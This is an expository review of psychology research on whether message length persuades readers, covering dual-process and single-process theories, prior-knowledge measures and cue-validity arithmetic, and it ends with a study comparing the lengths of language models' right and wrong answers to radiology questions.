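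A later experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987), compared nine arguments with three. The researchers worried that the supposedly involved participants in earlier work hadn't really been involved, so they let students in the high-involvement group vote on the questions for their own final exam. The check on involvement was significant, but neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant effect on any other measure, and there was no significant interaction between them.

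The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, which may explain the result for the involved students. If strong arguments help and weak ones hurt, moderate ones may do neither. This doesn't explain the result for the uninvolved students, who should have relied on the number of arguments whatever their quality. The researchers suggested that mentioning a final exam question had made everyone more diligent. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and their own check showed that the two groups differed in involvement, which counts somewhat against it.

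The Rotman researchers proposed that people see someone who gives many arguments as both knowledgeable and biased. The first impression makes the message more persuasive and the second makes it less so. These effects may cancel out, which is another way an experiment could find no effect of argument quantity even though readers noticed and reacted to it. Nothing in the 1987 experiment shows that this happened there.

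The subject of the message may matter too. Pozharliev (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness*, argues that more arguments ease buyers' worries about practical products but not about products bought for pleasure. Chaiken also found that the features she varied had a stronger effect in messages about trimesters than in messages about sleep.

Friedrich and colleagues (1996) tested what happens when a writer adds weak arguments to strong ones instead of replacing the strong ones. They used the senior exam again and varied readers' involvement, the number of strong arguments and the number of weak arguments in every combination. Both dual-process models imply that careful readers will hold the weak arguments against the message, but the few earlier studies had produced conflicting results. In this experiment, the weak arguments clearly reduced opinion change.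 The thoughts readers listed suggested that they had combined their favourable reactions to some arguments with their unfavourable reactions to others.

More recent work on other topics supports this. *The paradox of argument strength* (2024) reports four experiments in which clearly weak arguments reduced the effect of a strong one on opinions about building a railway, renovation and a full-body health check. The researchers contrast two ways readers might combine arguments. Readers might add them up, so that each one contributes something, or form an overall impression, which works more like an average. If a strong argument is worth 8 and a weak one 2, adding gives 10 for the pair, which is better than the strong argument alone, while averaging gives 5, which is worse. The researchers concluded that their readers were averaging.

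Simple averaging has trouble explaining the 1984 results, because nine strong arguments have the same average as three. It works if the reader's initial opinion is included in the average. Suppose that opinion is worth 4, each strong argument 8 and each weak argument 2. Three strong arguments then bring the average to 7 and nine bring it to 7.6, while three weak ones lower it to 2.5 and nine lower it to 2.2. Adding can also explain the results if weak arguments have negative values. That is plausible in these experiments, since researchers usually pick weak arguments because they draw mostly objections. The two accounts differ on the effect of adding a mediocre argument, one that draws slightly more approval than objection, to a strong case. It should help a little if readers add and hurt a little if they average.

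### Adding text without adding reasons

Extra arguments give even a careful reader something new to think about, so experiments that vary the number of arguments can't show how people respond to padding. Experiments that add text but keep the same arguments come closer. The 1985 experiment did this, but it also added detail.

Another way to lengthen a message is to repeat its arguments. In three experiments, researchers showed people persuasive arguments either once or twice. When people processed the content only a little, repetition made both weak and strong arguments more persuasive. The researchers attribute this to familiarity, which people take as a sign in an argument's favour. A long text that keeps restating its main point could therefore persuade a casual reader who doesn't treat length itself as a sign of a strong case. This may matter for the 1985 result, because a writer who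 expands an argument without adding a point is likely to repeat parts of it. But the experiments repeated whole arguments, so they don't show whether rewording a point within a paragraph has the same effect.

Some of the best evidence on irrelevant text comes from studies of explanations rather than persuasive messages. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people short explanations of psychological findings. Some included a remark about the brain that didn't help explain the finding, such as that scans had shown activity in a certain region. People without expertise in neuroscience, including students taking a course in it, found explanations with the remark more satisfying, especially bad ones, but neuroscience experts didn't.

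Adding a remark about the brain to an explanation also makes it longer, so the added length might be why people find such explanations more satisfying. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested this in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. People found explanations more satisfying when they were longer and when they included neuroscience, and the two effects were independent.

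This supports the idea that people like longer explanations, in a setting unrelated to environmental policy or senior exams. But participants rated how satisfying an explanation was, and someone can find an explanation satisfying without believing it. The result also suggests that the content of the added text matters, since an irrelevant sentence about brain scans looks like evidence in a way that equally long filler does not.

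### What each kind of length predicts

The three kinds of length lead to different predictions for a reader who does not check the arguments and for one who does.

| What the writer adds | Reader who does not check | Reader who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Agrees more, because the text is longer | Doesn't change, or gets annoyed |
| Reasons | Agrees more, whether the new reasons are strong or weak | Agrees more if the new reasons are strong, less if they are weak |
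| Detail or evidence | Agrees more, because the text is longer and looks better supported | Agrees more if the detail supports the reason, less if it reveals a problem |

The row for reasons has the most evidence, though the 1987 experiment goes against the prediction for readers who do not check. The evidence for the row on words is weaker. In the 1985 experiment, low-knowledge readers' opinions shifted more after the long messages, but those messages also contained more detail. None of these experiments varied detail while holding the number of words and reasons fixed.

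An experiment could do that with the Mill Street texts. If readers who don't check the arguments respond only to the amount of text, all three longer versions should persuade them equally, and more than the short one. If they count reasons, the version with four should persuade them most. If they look for signs of evidence, the version with the accident figures should. Any of these results would be compatible with the 1984 experiment, in which more reasons always came with more text.

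The main experiments on argument quantity varied how much readers cared, not how much they knew. A reader who cares a lot but knows little might study and remember all four reasons for closing Mill Street and still not know whether closing a street reduces injuries.

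## What counts as prior knowledge

A reader who cares about Mill Street but knows nothing about road injuries would count as low in knowledge by almost any standard. Other readers are harder to classify, because the number of items someone lists in a few minutes may not match how much they know, how much of it is true, or how well informed they feel.

### Three readers who are hard to place

A student who listed eight items would be placed in the high-knowledge group, even if those items included claims that recycling wastes more energy than it saves, that acid rain is a natural cycle and that endangered animals do better in zoos. Neither Wood nor Wood and colleagues mention checking whether the items were true.

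This student has many beliefs to test a message against, so we might expect its length to matter less to him, even though those beliefs are mistaken. He could still appear to tell strong arguments from weak ones in the experiment, because the researchers used other readers' reactions to decide which arguments were strong. If those readers shared his mistakes, he would prefer the same arguments as they did. When high-knowledge readers respond to argument quality, this shows that they agree with the pretest readers, but not that their beliefs are accurate.

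Suppose an ecologist takes the same test and spends her two minutes on one careful sentence about habitat loss. Her one belief and two actions make three items, which puts her in the low-knowledge group with students who have never thought about the subject. But when the speaker mentions that burning coal puts sulphur dioxide in the air, that will remind her of much that she didn't write down.

On a familiar topic like the environment, where most people could list something, Kallgren and Wood expected the listing measure to reflect how accessible the information is. On a less familiar topic, they expected it to depend mostly on how much a person knows. To support the idea that the lists reflect how people organise information in memory, they cite unpublished data from 29 students, in which the number of items listed correlated .41 with the time students took to respond to statements about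 preservation. Taken literally, this means that students who listed more tended to respond more slowly, but easier access should have made them faster. Perhaps the times were scored so that higher meant faster, but the paper doesn't say so.

The third difficult case is a reader who feels informed but is not. Here a listing task has an advantage over asking people how much they know, because they have to produce something. The two measures still overlap, since Wood's students who listed many actions rated their own knowledge higher (10.1 out of 15) than the others did (8.3). The number of beliefs they listed was not significantly related to these ratings.

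In a footnote, Wood and colleagues add that the actions people listed also predicted opinion change better than their beliefs did. This counts against the idea that the measure captures knowledge, because a list of actions looks more like a record of commitment. Someone who returns bottles every week can list several actions without knowing anything about whether environmental rules raise unemployment.

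Wood offered three explanations for the same difference in 1982. People may hold opinions more firmly when they base them on their own experience. They may also make up beliefs while filling in the boxes but have to remember actions, so the count of beliefs would contain more error. Or the topic may matter, since people have many chances in daily life to do something about the environment and few to do something about an issue like tax reform. Her experiments and the 1985 one used the same topic, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

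Counting the items people can list also misses what they know about how many good and bad features a brand has. Alba and Marmorstein (1987) found in a series of experiments, reported in *The effects of frequency knowledge on consumer decision making*, that this knowledge can influence judgment and choice. A shopper might remember that one camera had seven good points and another had four, but forget what the points were. She would do badly on a listing task despite knowing something relevant. Judging by a count can therefore be a way of using prior knowledge, although the two tend to seem like opposites in the persuasion experiments.

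### Caring about the topic

Involvement might explain some of what researchers attribute to knowledge. In a pretest with 48 students, Wood and colleagues found that the number of items students listed correlated .51 with how involved they said they were in the topic. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .26 to .69. A correlation of .51 means that the two measures share about a quarter of their variation, but knowledge and involvement may overlap more than that, because psychological measures are noisy and even two measures of the same thing rarely correlate perfectly. In the 1982 study, Wood asked students how important preservation was to them and how involved they were in it, and the answers to these two very similar questions correlated only .62.

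The researchers argued that involvement affects opinions through knowledge. On this view, someone who cares about the environment pays attention to it, so she has more to recall, and what she recalls protects her opinion from a new message. This is plausible, but the correlation fits equally well with the possibility that caring makes people both write longer lists and read more carefully, and that the knowledge they list does not itself affect their opinions.

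We could separate the effects of knowledge and involvement by comparing readers who care equally but know different amounts. Wood and colleagues did not report such a comparison. When Wood sorted her students in 1982 by how involved they said they were, she got much the same results as when she sorted them by the actions they had listed. Involved students changed their opinions less, just as students with long lists did. Her data therefore can't show that knowledge matters apart from involvement.

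### General ability and confidence

Some people write long lists because they write quickly, have good memories or are keen to fill in boxes. If the listing task measured these general traits, a long list on any topic would predict how a reader responds to a message about the environment. Wood and colleagues tested this with the students' lists about psychological research, which did not significantly predict opinion change on preservation.

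They described this as similar to the earlier findings, which were more mixed. In 1982, lists about abortion did not predict opinion change on preservation. Lists of actions related to psychological research did, though only in the persuasion experiment and more weakly than lists of actions related to the environment. Students who had listed few research actions changed their opinions more (p < .05). Students who had taken part in more research may have been warier of the supposed interview, but Wood offered no explanation.

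These checks make it unlikely that general ability accounts for most of the relation between long lists and resistance to persuasion, but an experiment with 120 readers could easily miss a smaller contribution. The checks also provide little support for the claim that topic knowledge in particular reduces the effect of message length. Lists about psychological research produced no significant effects, but the interaction between message length and lists about the environment wasn't significant either, so the researchers had no clear effect to compare with.

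The unrelated lists also can't rule out other topic-specific influences, such as involvement or the strength of a reader's starting opinion. The students who listed many environmental actions in 1982 already favoured preservation more before the message (14.15 on a 15-point scale, compared with 13.22 for the others). Wood adjusted statistically for these starting opinions, but not for how firmly they were held, and an opinion at the end of the scale may be held more firmly than one nearer the middle.

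Confidence is even harder to separate from knowledge, because Wood and colleagues did not measure it. A reader who feels he already knows the answer, rightly or wrongly, might resist a long message. He would then respond to length like a high-knowledge reader, but would not necessarily be better at judging the arguments. This is a reason to treat ignoring length and responding to argument quality as separate findings.

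### Did low-knowledge people rely on cues in other experiments?

Every student in the 1982 persuasion experiment received the same message, so the experiment couldn't test whether low-knowledge readers relied more on a cue. It showed only that people with less to recall were easier to persuade. On a scale where higher numbers mean more change, students with short lists of both kinds scored 5.68 and those with long lists of both scored 3.26.

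A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to the claim about cues, though participants had no persuasive message to read. Wood asked about 90 students to present prepared arguments for preservation to two people on campus and then ask them to sign a petition. She put five dollars in front of half the students as payment and offered the others nothing. After the students agreed, but before any went out, she asked for their own opinion. She expected those who couldn't recall doing much for the environment to work out their opinion from the situation. If offered money, they might conclude that they had agreed for the money and did not care so much about preservation.

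Among students who had listed few actions, those offered money moved further away from preservation than those offered nothing (4.54 compared with 3.05; higher numbers again mean more change). Among those who had listed many actions, the offer made almost no difference (2.76 and 2.77). The direct test of whether the groups differed was significant (F = 6.87, p < .05), unlike in the 1985 experiment.

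This is probably the best statistical evidence in the series that people with little to recall lean on outside cues. But the cue was a payment that students used to interpret their own behaviour, so the result doesn't show that such people also assume a long text is well supported. The payment also affected students who said they were uninvolved and had little effect on those who said they were involved (p < .01 for the interaction), so the same two explanations are possible as before.

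Kallgren and Wood studied whether people act on their opinions. They asked 49 Milwaukee students to list beliefs and actions and to respond to 18 statements about the environment. About two weeks later, an experimenter who seemed unconnected with the study phoned to invite them to join a recycling project. The 24 who agreed could leave out bottles and cans for collection over three weeks. They could also sign and circulate two petitions, one to protect endangered species and one to remove James Watt as US Secretary of the Interior.

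The researchers combined recycling and petition signing into a single score. Opinions hardly predicted this score among students with short lists (a slope of .19) but predicted it strongly among those with long lists (.84). This interaction between opinion and list length was significant (p < .05), but it comes from 24 people and was significant for only one of the four narrower measures of behaviour. The researchers had expected the narrower measures to work less well because they had measured opinion and recall in general terms. The length of students' lists about abortion and physical exercise made no significant difference.

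This study included no message, so it can't show how low-knowledge readers use cues. It does suggest that the lists measure something real about how people hold an opinion. That could be knowledge, but it could also be how much they care about the issue, since people who care also tend to act on it.

In 1988, Wood and Kallgren replaced length with features of the communicator. Kallgren and Wood report that readers with less to recall seemed more likely to rely on simple rules such as "likable communicators are credible", so the earlier pattern apparently held again. They give no figures and don't say whether readers with less and more to recall differed significantly in a direct test, which was the weak point in 1985. The 1988 study also can't count as a replication of the length effect, because someone who trusts a pleasant speaker may not be impressed by a long text.

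### Knowledge as a property of the topic

*Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff's 1985 dissertation at Michigan State University, gives knowledge a different role. Stiff objected that Petty and Cacioppo's theory makes readers choose between examining the arguments and using cues. He preferred the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's model, in which attention capacity increases with a task's demands, up to a limit. In this model, a person can do two things at once as long as the main one leaves some capacity to spare.

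On this model, readers with little at stake give little attention to anything. Readers with a moderate stake have enough attention for both the arguments and the cues, and readers with a lot at stake give nearly all their attention to the arguments. Knowledge makes reading more efficient, so a knowledgeable reader can take in more of everything. Stiff therefore predicted that knowledge would strengthen the effects of both arguments and cues. Wood and her colleagues expected the opposite for cues.

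He tested this with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It covered 31 estimates of how supporting information affects attitudes, from 19 publications with about 4,700 participants. Almost none of these studies had measured involvement or knowledge, so five doctoral students in communication rated how involved college students would have been in each topic, and how much they would have known about it, when the study came out. Ten of the estimates also covered the effect of the source's credibility. The table gives the average effects as correlations, where 0 means no effect.

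| Rated level | Supporting information, by involvement | Supporting information, by knowledge | Credibility, by involvement | Credibility, by knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | .12 | .21 | .12 | .08 |
| Medium | .18 | .19 | .24 | .24 |
| High | .30 | .25 | .05 | .21 |

Stiff's predictions held for involvement but not for knowledge. Supporting information had about the same effect at all three levels of knowledge. Credibility had a small effect on low-knowledge audiences and a larger one on the other two groups. Stiff had predicted a steady increase, so he counted this as a failure too. The credibility result fits even less well with the idea that people who know little rely on cues, since low-knowledge audiences responded to credibility the least.

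That finding is weaker than it looks. Judging by the sample sizes, the low-knowledge figure for credibility comes from two studies, and one of them, an experiment on analogies by McCroskey and Combs, had more than 500 of the roughly 640 participants. If something about that experiment made credibility unimportant, it would skew the whole comparison. The ratings also apply to topics, not individual readers. An audience that knows little about a topic on average can include well-informed people, and the 1985 claim is about differences between readers of the same message.

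"Supporting information" is a mixed category as well. Some studies added evidence to a message, others added arguments, and others improved the arguments. If low-knowledge readers treat the amount of material as a cue, they would respond to some of these changes without evaluating the content. Low- and high-knowledge readers could then be responding to the same material for different reasons, and the flat results for knowledge would not reveal this.

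Stiff suggested two explanations of his own. The first is that knowledgeable readers may be able to process arguments more efficiently but be no more motivated to do so. Only one of the studies with a knowledgeable audience used an audience that was also highly involved. The second is that knowledgeable readers may examine arguments more efficiently but use the extra capacity to think of objections, so that the two effects cancel out. He recommended an experiment that manipulates knowledge while holding involvement constant.

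### Giving readers knowledge

In the Purdue dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, Johnson varied involvement by connecting the topic with outcomes that participants wanted, and compared the effects of strong and weak arguments. In the first of two experiments, participants rated their own knowledge. In the second, Johnson varied knowledge experimentally, so that people who already cared about the topic wouldn't automatically end up in the high-knowledge group.

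In both experiments, strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones among involved participants, but only if their knowledge was low. Johnson concluded that this kind of involvement may matter mainly when an attitude is easy to change, and may not affect better-established attitudes.

Johnson's low-knowledge participants responded more to argument quality when they had a reason to care. This fits poorly with a simple reading of the 1985 experiment, in which people who know little cannot use argument quality and so fall back on length. The low-knowledge students in Milwaukee might also have responded more to quality with a reason to care. The pretest students rated the topic as only moderately involving (9.91 out of 15), and nothing in the experiment gave readers a personal stake in it. If their problem was partly motivation, asking them to try harder might have helped. Johnson's result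 doesn't show that knowledgeable people ignored quality, since strong arguments might have had the same advantage with them whether they cared or not.

### The argument from knowledge to judgment

The claim that knowledge makes readers attend to argument quality, and away from length, needs several steps:

1. A reader who knows more about the topic can recall relevant facts while reading.
2. Those facts help her tell good arguments from bad ones.
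3. She makes the effort to use them.
4. Her opinion then follows what she finds.
5. Once she has examined the arguments, she gives the length of the message little weight.

Some independent evidence supports the assumption that people who recall more facts about an issue are better at judging arguments about it. Stiff cites a 1971 study in which Harte found that highly or moderately informed people applied tests of evidence more accurately than poorly informed people. But the facts have to be true and relevant to the argument, and counting the facts a reader lists doesn't measure either. A reader who knows a lot about recycling, for example, may know nothing that helps her judge an argument about foreign oil.

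Knowing a lot about a subject doesn't mean a person will read about it carefully. Someone who has read a hundred articles about recycling might skim the next one because she already knows the subject. If she does read it carefully, she may use her knowledge to defend the view she already holds. *Working Knowledge, Cognitive Processing, and Attitudes: On the Determinants of Bias* (Biek, Wood and Chaiken, 1996) takes up this problem.

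The step about length is the least secure. In Stiff's model, a knowledgeable reader should find it easier to examine the arguments and consider length at the same time. She may well ignore length when her judgment of the content is clear. But when the arguments are closely matched, or concern a part of the topic she doesn't know, she may have as much reason as anyone else to be impressed by a long message.

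People who lack the relevant facts can still judge some arguments, so the claim about low-knowledge readers needs separate support. A reader needs no background in energy policy to notice that the coal argument in the weak Milwaukee message concedes part of the opposing case. But if a weak argument cited a false statistic, careful reading alone wouldn't reveal the flaw. The prior knowledge a reader needs therefore depends on the kind of flaw in the message, which the researchers didn't vary.

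## Whether length is a shortcut or a piece of evidence

One reader trusts a long message because the long messages he has read were usually well supported. A more knowledgeable reader checks the claims about coal against what she remembers. They are reasoning in much the same way, since both draw a conclusion from something they already believe and a relevant fact they notice. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) built a theory of persuasion, the unimodel, on that similarity.

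### One kind of inference

Kruglanski and Thompson give the example of an environmental specialist, Dr. Smith, who argues for a ban on freon in household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener already believes that governments should ban whatever thins the ozone layer. She combines this belief with Dr. Smith's claim about freon and concludes that freon should be banned. Another listener has no views on ozone but believes that if an expert offers an opinion, the opinion is valid. He knows that Dr. Smith is an expert and reaches the same conclusion. Dual-process theorists would say that an argument persuaded her and a cue persuaded him. Kruglanski and Thompson hold that both listeners used an if-then rule to draw a conclusion from evidence, and that only the content of the rules differed.

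The length heuristic has the same form. The rule is "if a message is long, it is probably well supported", and the evidence is that this message is long. Evidence here means anything the reader considers relevant to the conclusion, even if it is poor evidence. A devout person may give more weight to a religious authority than to a flawless argument, and someone who distrusts institutions may give more weight to a flawed argument than to an expert's credentials.

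The theory agrees with the dual-process models that motivation and ability determine how much of the evidence a reader takes in, but it denies that cues and arguments require different kinds of processing. Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to Tylenol caplets and tablets. A caplet may contain more of the drug than a tablet, and the dose affects a headache, but the shape doesn't. Similarly, an argument may be longer, harder or more relevant than a cue, but length, difficulty and relevance affect persuasion in the same way whether they belong to an argument or a cue.

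They also divide ability into two parts. The first, which includes prior knowledge, is having the relevant beliefs in memory, such as a physician's knowledge of which pattern on a scan means a slipped disk. The second is having enough free attention to use those beliefs. A reader who knows a lot about energy has many rules that apply to what a message says about coal, while a reader who knows little has few such rules but probably has one about length.

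### Long cues and short arguments

Many experiments seem to contradict the theory that cues and arguments work in the same way. In the 1981 exam study, for example, having a stake in the outcome made argument quality matter more and source expertise matter less, which would be odd if the theory were true.

Kruglanski and Thompson reply that the experimenters had made the cues short and easy and the arguments long and hard. Students in the exam study got a brief statement about who had written the report, followed by eight developed arguments. If students with little at stake take in only what is short and comes early, the cue will sway them regardless of its content. Kruglanski and Thompson looked at 13 prominent dual-process experiments and judged the cue easier to process in every one. In their table, the cue comes before the arguments in ten and alongside them in three, though they report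 nine and four in the text. The table lists the cue and the arguments as about equally long in two of the 13, including Chaiken's 1980 study, so a difference in length can't explain all the results.

They then reported four experiments with students at the University of Maryland, again about a compulsory exam for seniors. In the first three, the cue was long. Students read a one-page résumé that presented a Mr. Whittaker either as an expert who had worked on university curricula or as a non-expert who had worked on physical education for young children. All the students then read the same letter from him in favour of the exam, with two strong arguments and four moderately weak ones, and gave their opinion on a scale from −4 to 4.

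The first experiment, with about 100 students, varied whether the exam might affect them. In the second, with about 110, the exam might affect all of them, but half had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while reading. The third, with about 125, repeated the second and added a two-sentence version of the résumé. The table shows how much more the students agreed with the expert than with the non-expert.

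| Experiment | Résumé | Full attention and a stake | Little at stake, or distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One page | 1.17 | −0.53 (little at stake) |
| Second | One page | 1.45 | −0.74 (distracted) |
| Third | One page | 1.86 | −1.08 (distracted) |
| Third | Two sentences | 1.09 | 1.86 (distracted) |

When the résumé was long, expertise persuaded only the students who had both a reason and the attention to read it. Earlier work had found the same pattern for argument quality. When the résumé was short, distraction did not weaken the effect of expertise. The interaction between expertise and involvement was significant in the first experiment, as was the interaction between expertise and distraction in the second. In the third, the three-way interaction, which tests whether résumé length changed the effect of distraction, was also significant (F = 6.10, p < .02).

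The single-process account predicts that students who don't take in a long résumé will ignore it, so the expert's advantage in the last column should shrink to zero. Instead, the expert did worse than the non-expert in all three experiments. Chance could easily produce the first two reversals, but the third was close to significant. The account doesn't predict these reversals, yet they make up part of the interactions that are supposed to support it.

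The fourth experiment is cleaner because it used no cues. The 174 students read two one-sentence arguments, then a letter with six longer ones, and the researchers varied the strength of each set separately. Among students with little at stake, strong brief arguments beat weak ones by 1.27 points, while the strength of the long arguments made almost no difference (0.08). Among students with more at stake, the difference was 0.20 for the brief arguments and 1.61 for the long ones. The brief arguments thus had the effect that cues usually have. But they also came first, so we can't tell whether brevity or position was responsible. In a footnote, Kruglanski and Thompson discuss a 1994 study by Haugtvedt and Wegener, who gave readers two opposing messages of comparable strength. Readers with little at stake followed the second message more, which seems to conflict with the idea that they rely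 on whatever comes first. Kruglanski and Thompson suggest some ways to reconcile the results, for instance that involved readers had already made up their minds during the first message.

None of these experiments varied the length of the persuasive message itself. Length would be unusually hard to test in this way because readers see it at a glance. In the 1985 experiment, noticing the length took no effort, but judging the arguments meant reading for a minute or two and recalling facts about the environment. Kruglanski and Thompson object to exactly this imbalance.

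### The dual-process reply

The article, published in *Psychological Inquiry*, drew comments from the researchers it criticised. In *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) answered 15 commentaries, including one by Petty and colleagues and one by Chaiken and colleagues.

Dual-process theorists could draw much of their defence from Petty and Cacioppo's existing theory, in which the same fact can work as a cue when people think little and as an argument when they think a lot. For example, an attractive person in an advertisement for a beauty product might simply make the product appealing, or might be evidence that it works. On this reading, the Maryland students who studied the long résumé were on the central route because they were thinking carefully about relevant information, so the experiments don't contradict the theory.

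Another defence is that the expert's résumé made students read his arguments more kindly. Chaiken and Maheswaran had found this kind of bias in 1994 when the arguments were ambiguous, and the letter in the first three Maryland experiments mixed strong and weak arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson checked the thoughts the students listed. When the résumé was long, thoughts about the letter's arguments didn't explain the key interactions, but thoughts about the exam in general and new arguments the students came up with themselves did. When the résumé was short, Kruglanski and Thompson did find the bias that Chaiken and Maheswaran had reported.

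The first defence works, but it considerably weakens the position it supports. If any content can be a cue or an argument depending on how much the reader thinks, then the amount of thinking explains most of the difference, and Kruglanski and Thompson already accept that people vary in how much they think. The remaining dispute is whether thinking little is a different kind of process from thinking a lot.

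*Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion?* (2022) sides with Petty and Cacioppo, arguing that their theory can allow for everything the unimodel explains. That may be true, but a theory that allows nearly every result gets little support from any of them. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists this flexibility among the main criticisms of the theory. It also reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, covering 134 effects, broadly confirmed the theory's central prediction. If that prediction is that argument quality matters more to people who think more, the unimodel makes it too, at least for long or difficult arguments.

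### How much a long message should count

If length is evidence, its strength is its cue validity, meaning how well it distinguishes right messages from wrong ones. Suppose a reader has seen 200 messages, 100 right and 100 wrong, and that 60 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones were long. Before seeing the length of another message from the same mixture, the reader should be 50% confident that it is right. Since 60 of the 100 long messages were right, that confidence should rise to 60% if the message is long and fall to 40% if it is short.

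Long messages make up 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so seeing that a message is long multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), whatever they were before. Even odds become 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance that the message is right.

Length helps somewhat more when someone has to choose between two messages, one right and one wrong. The right one is long and the wrong one short in 36% of such pairs (0.6 × 0.6), and the reverse is true in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In the other 48% they are the same length. When the lengths differ, the longer message is the right one 69% of the time.

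Now suppose that writers can make any text longer without effort, and that 80 of 100 right messages and 80 of 100 wrong ones are long. Half of the long messages are right, so length should leave the reader at 50%. If he keeps his old rule, he goes to 60% and is ten points too confident in every long message and ten points too doubtful about every short one. He is still reasoning from evidence as before, but his belief about long messages is out of date.

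He may also keep that belief for a long time. To notice that length has stopped being a reliable guide, he would need to find out which of the messages he read were right, which is hard for someone who knows little about the subject.

The 1985 experiment resembled this second world. The researchers wrote every argument in a long and a short form, so a message's length was no guide to its strength. The readers had no way to know this. A student who judged by length, a rule that had served him well outside the laboratory, would have looked foolish in the experiment, especially if he read the long, weak message.

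### What happens when the reader can check

A knowledgeable reader has evidence of her own because she can check the arguments against what she knows. Suppose she starts at even odds and her check shifts them sixfold in one direction or the other. Her odds become 1 to 6 (14%) if the arguments look bad and 6 to 1 (86%) if they look good. She then takes the length into account by the same rule as everyone else.

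| Reader | Confidence before considering length | If the message is long | If it is short | Gap between long and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't check | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Checked, arguments look bad | 14% | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Checked, arguments look good | 86% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

Length multiplies the odds by 1.5 for all three readers. But this changes a reader's confidence less when she is already fairly sure, so length has half the effect on readers who can check. One rule of inference makes low-knowledge readers respond more to length and high-knowledge readers respond more to argument quality. An experimenter who saw this pattern might conclude that the two groups process messages differently, even though both use the same rule.

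This fits the 1985 figures reasonably well. If opinions move in proportion to confidence, which is a big simplification, the 1.5-point length effect among low-knowledge readers implies an effect of about 0.75 points among high-knowledge readers. The observed effect was only 0.1, but its confidence interval easily includes 0.75. For this rule alone to produce an effect as small as 0.1, the knowledgeable readers' check would have to shift the odds about sixtyfold, which seems too much to expect from psychology students who could list seven beliefs and actions.

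A single process can produce a very small length effect in another way. The calculation assumes that length gives the reader information that her check doesn't. If length matters only because long messages tend to contain better evidence, a reader who has judged the evidence herself learns nothing more from length, so it should have no effect on her.

The arithmetic also shows why the effect of knowledge is hard to separate from that of a firm opinion. A student who began at 14% because he was committed to preservation, without ever examining the arguments, would respond to length the same way as one who began there because he had checked the arguments and found them bad.

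The 1985 ratings fit neither account well. Under both, readers infer from a message's length that it is well supported, but the students rated the speaker of a long message as more expert without rating the message itself as clearly more valid.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The dual-process and single-process accounts both predict that length will matter more when readers are distracted, so distracting people while they read an ordinary long or short message wouldn't help decide between the accounts. On the dual-process account, distraction pushes readers towards cues such as length. On the single-process account, it stops them from checking the arguments but not from noticing the length.

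A better experiment would make length hard to notice and argument quality easy to judge, the reverse of the usual design. Readers could see sentences from two speakers mixed together, one at a time, so that they would have to keep count to know who had said more. Each speaker would give a single plain reason that anyone could evaluate. According to the single-process account, distraction should then remove the effect of length but not the effect of quality. Dual-process theorists would have to say in advance whether length still counts as a cue here, because otherwise their theory could fit either result.

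An experimenter could also make length uninformative by telling half the readers that a computer had padded or trimmed each message at random. If readers infer support from length, the length effect should disappear in this group. If it persists even though these readers can explain that length means nothing here, it probably comes from something more automatic, such as a learned association.

Evans and Stanovich (2013) argue that fast, autonomous processes supply a default response, which slower reasoning sometimes overrides. They define slower reasoning by its support for hypothetical thinking and its heavy reliance on working memory. This suggests that readers who have heard about the padding would ignore length when they can concentrate but fall back on it while remembering a nine-digit number.

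Even that result might not settle the matter. Kruglanski and Thompson could say that the warning about padding is one more piece of evidence, and that using it takes attention, as using any evidence does. *Only One?*, a 2013 commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that their model ends up resembling the unimodel they reject. *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* questions whether two-system theories are coherent and whether there is good evidence for two systems. The padding experiment would still be worth running, because it would show whether people stop trusting length once they have reason to.

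Researchers could also test Petty and Cacioppo's prediction that opinions based on arguments last longer than those based on cues. Kruglanski and Thompson think that only the amount of thinking matters. Some readers would study a long résumé and others an equally long set of arguments, and all would be asked for their opinions again a month later. If the readers had thought equally hard and both opinions lasted equally well, that would favour the single-process account.

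### Whether longer text is better text

How much readers should trust length depends on the kind of text, since its validity as a cue can be high in one setting and zero in another. We would expect length to be informative where adding to a text takes work that poor writers can't or won't do. A long Wikipedia article has probably had more editors than a two-line one, so it may well be better. A witness who saw an accident has details to report, while a liar has to invent them and risks contradicting himself. The useful sign there would be detail rather than word count, since a liar can talk at length without saying much. These are reasons to expect some validity, but they don't establish how much, and they get weaker when adding material takes little effort, as it does for a language model.

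Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, measured how the length of language models' answers related to their correctness. They gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, ranging from very small ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the question and options, and once with a report that a separate system had compiled from a radiology reference source. The researchers then compared the lengths of the right and wrong answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

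| Condition | Median length, right answers | Median length, wrong answers | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 280 tokens | 256 tokens | 0.04 |
| With the report | 660 tokens | 668 tokens | −0.004 |

Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is longer than a randomly chosen wrong one, minus the chance that it is shorter. A value of 0.04 means the right answer would be longer about 52% of the time. In the invented example with 60% and 40%, delta would be 0.20. The difference in the first row is statistically significant (p = .02), but each condition has more than 5,700 answers, so even a trivial difference can be significant. The second row shows no sign of a difference (p = .83).

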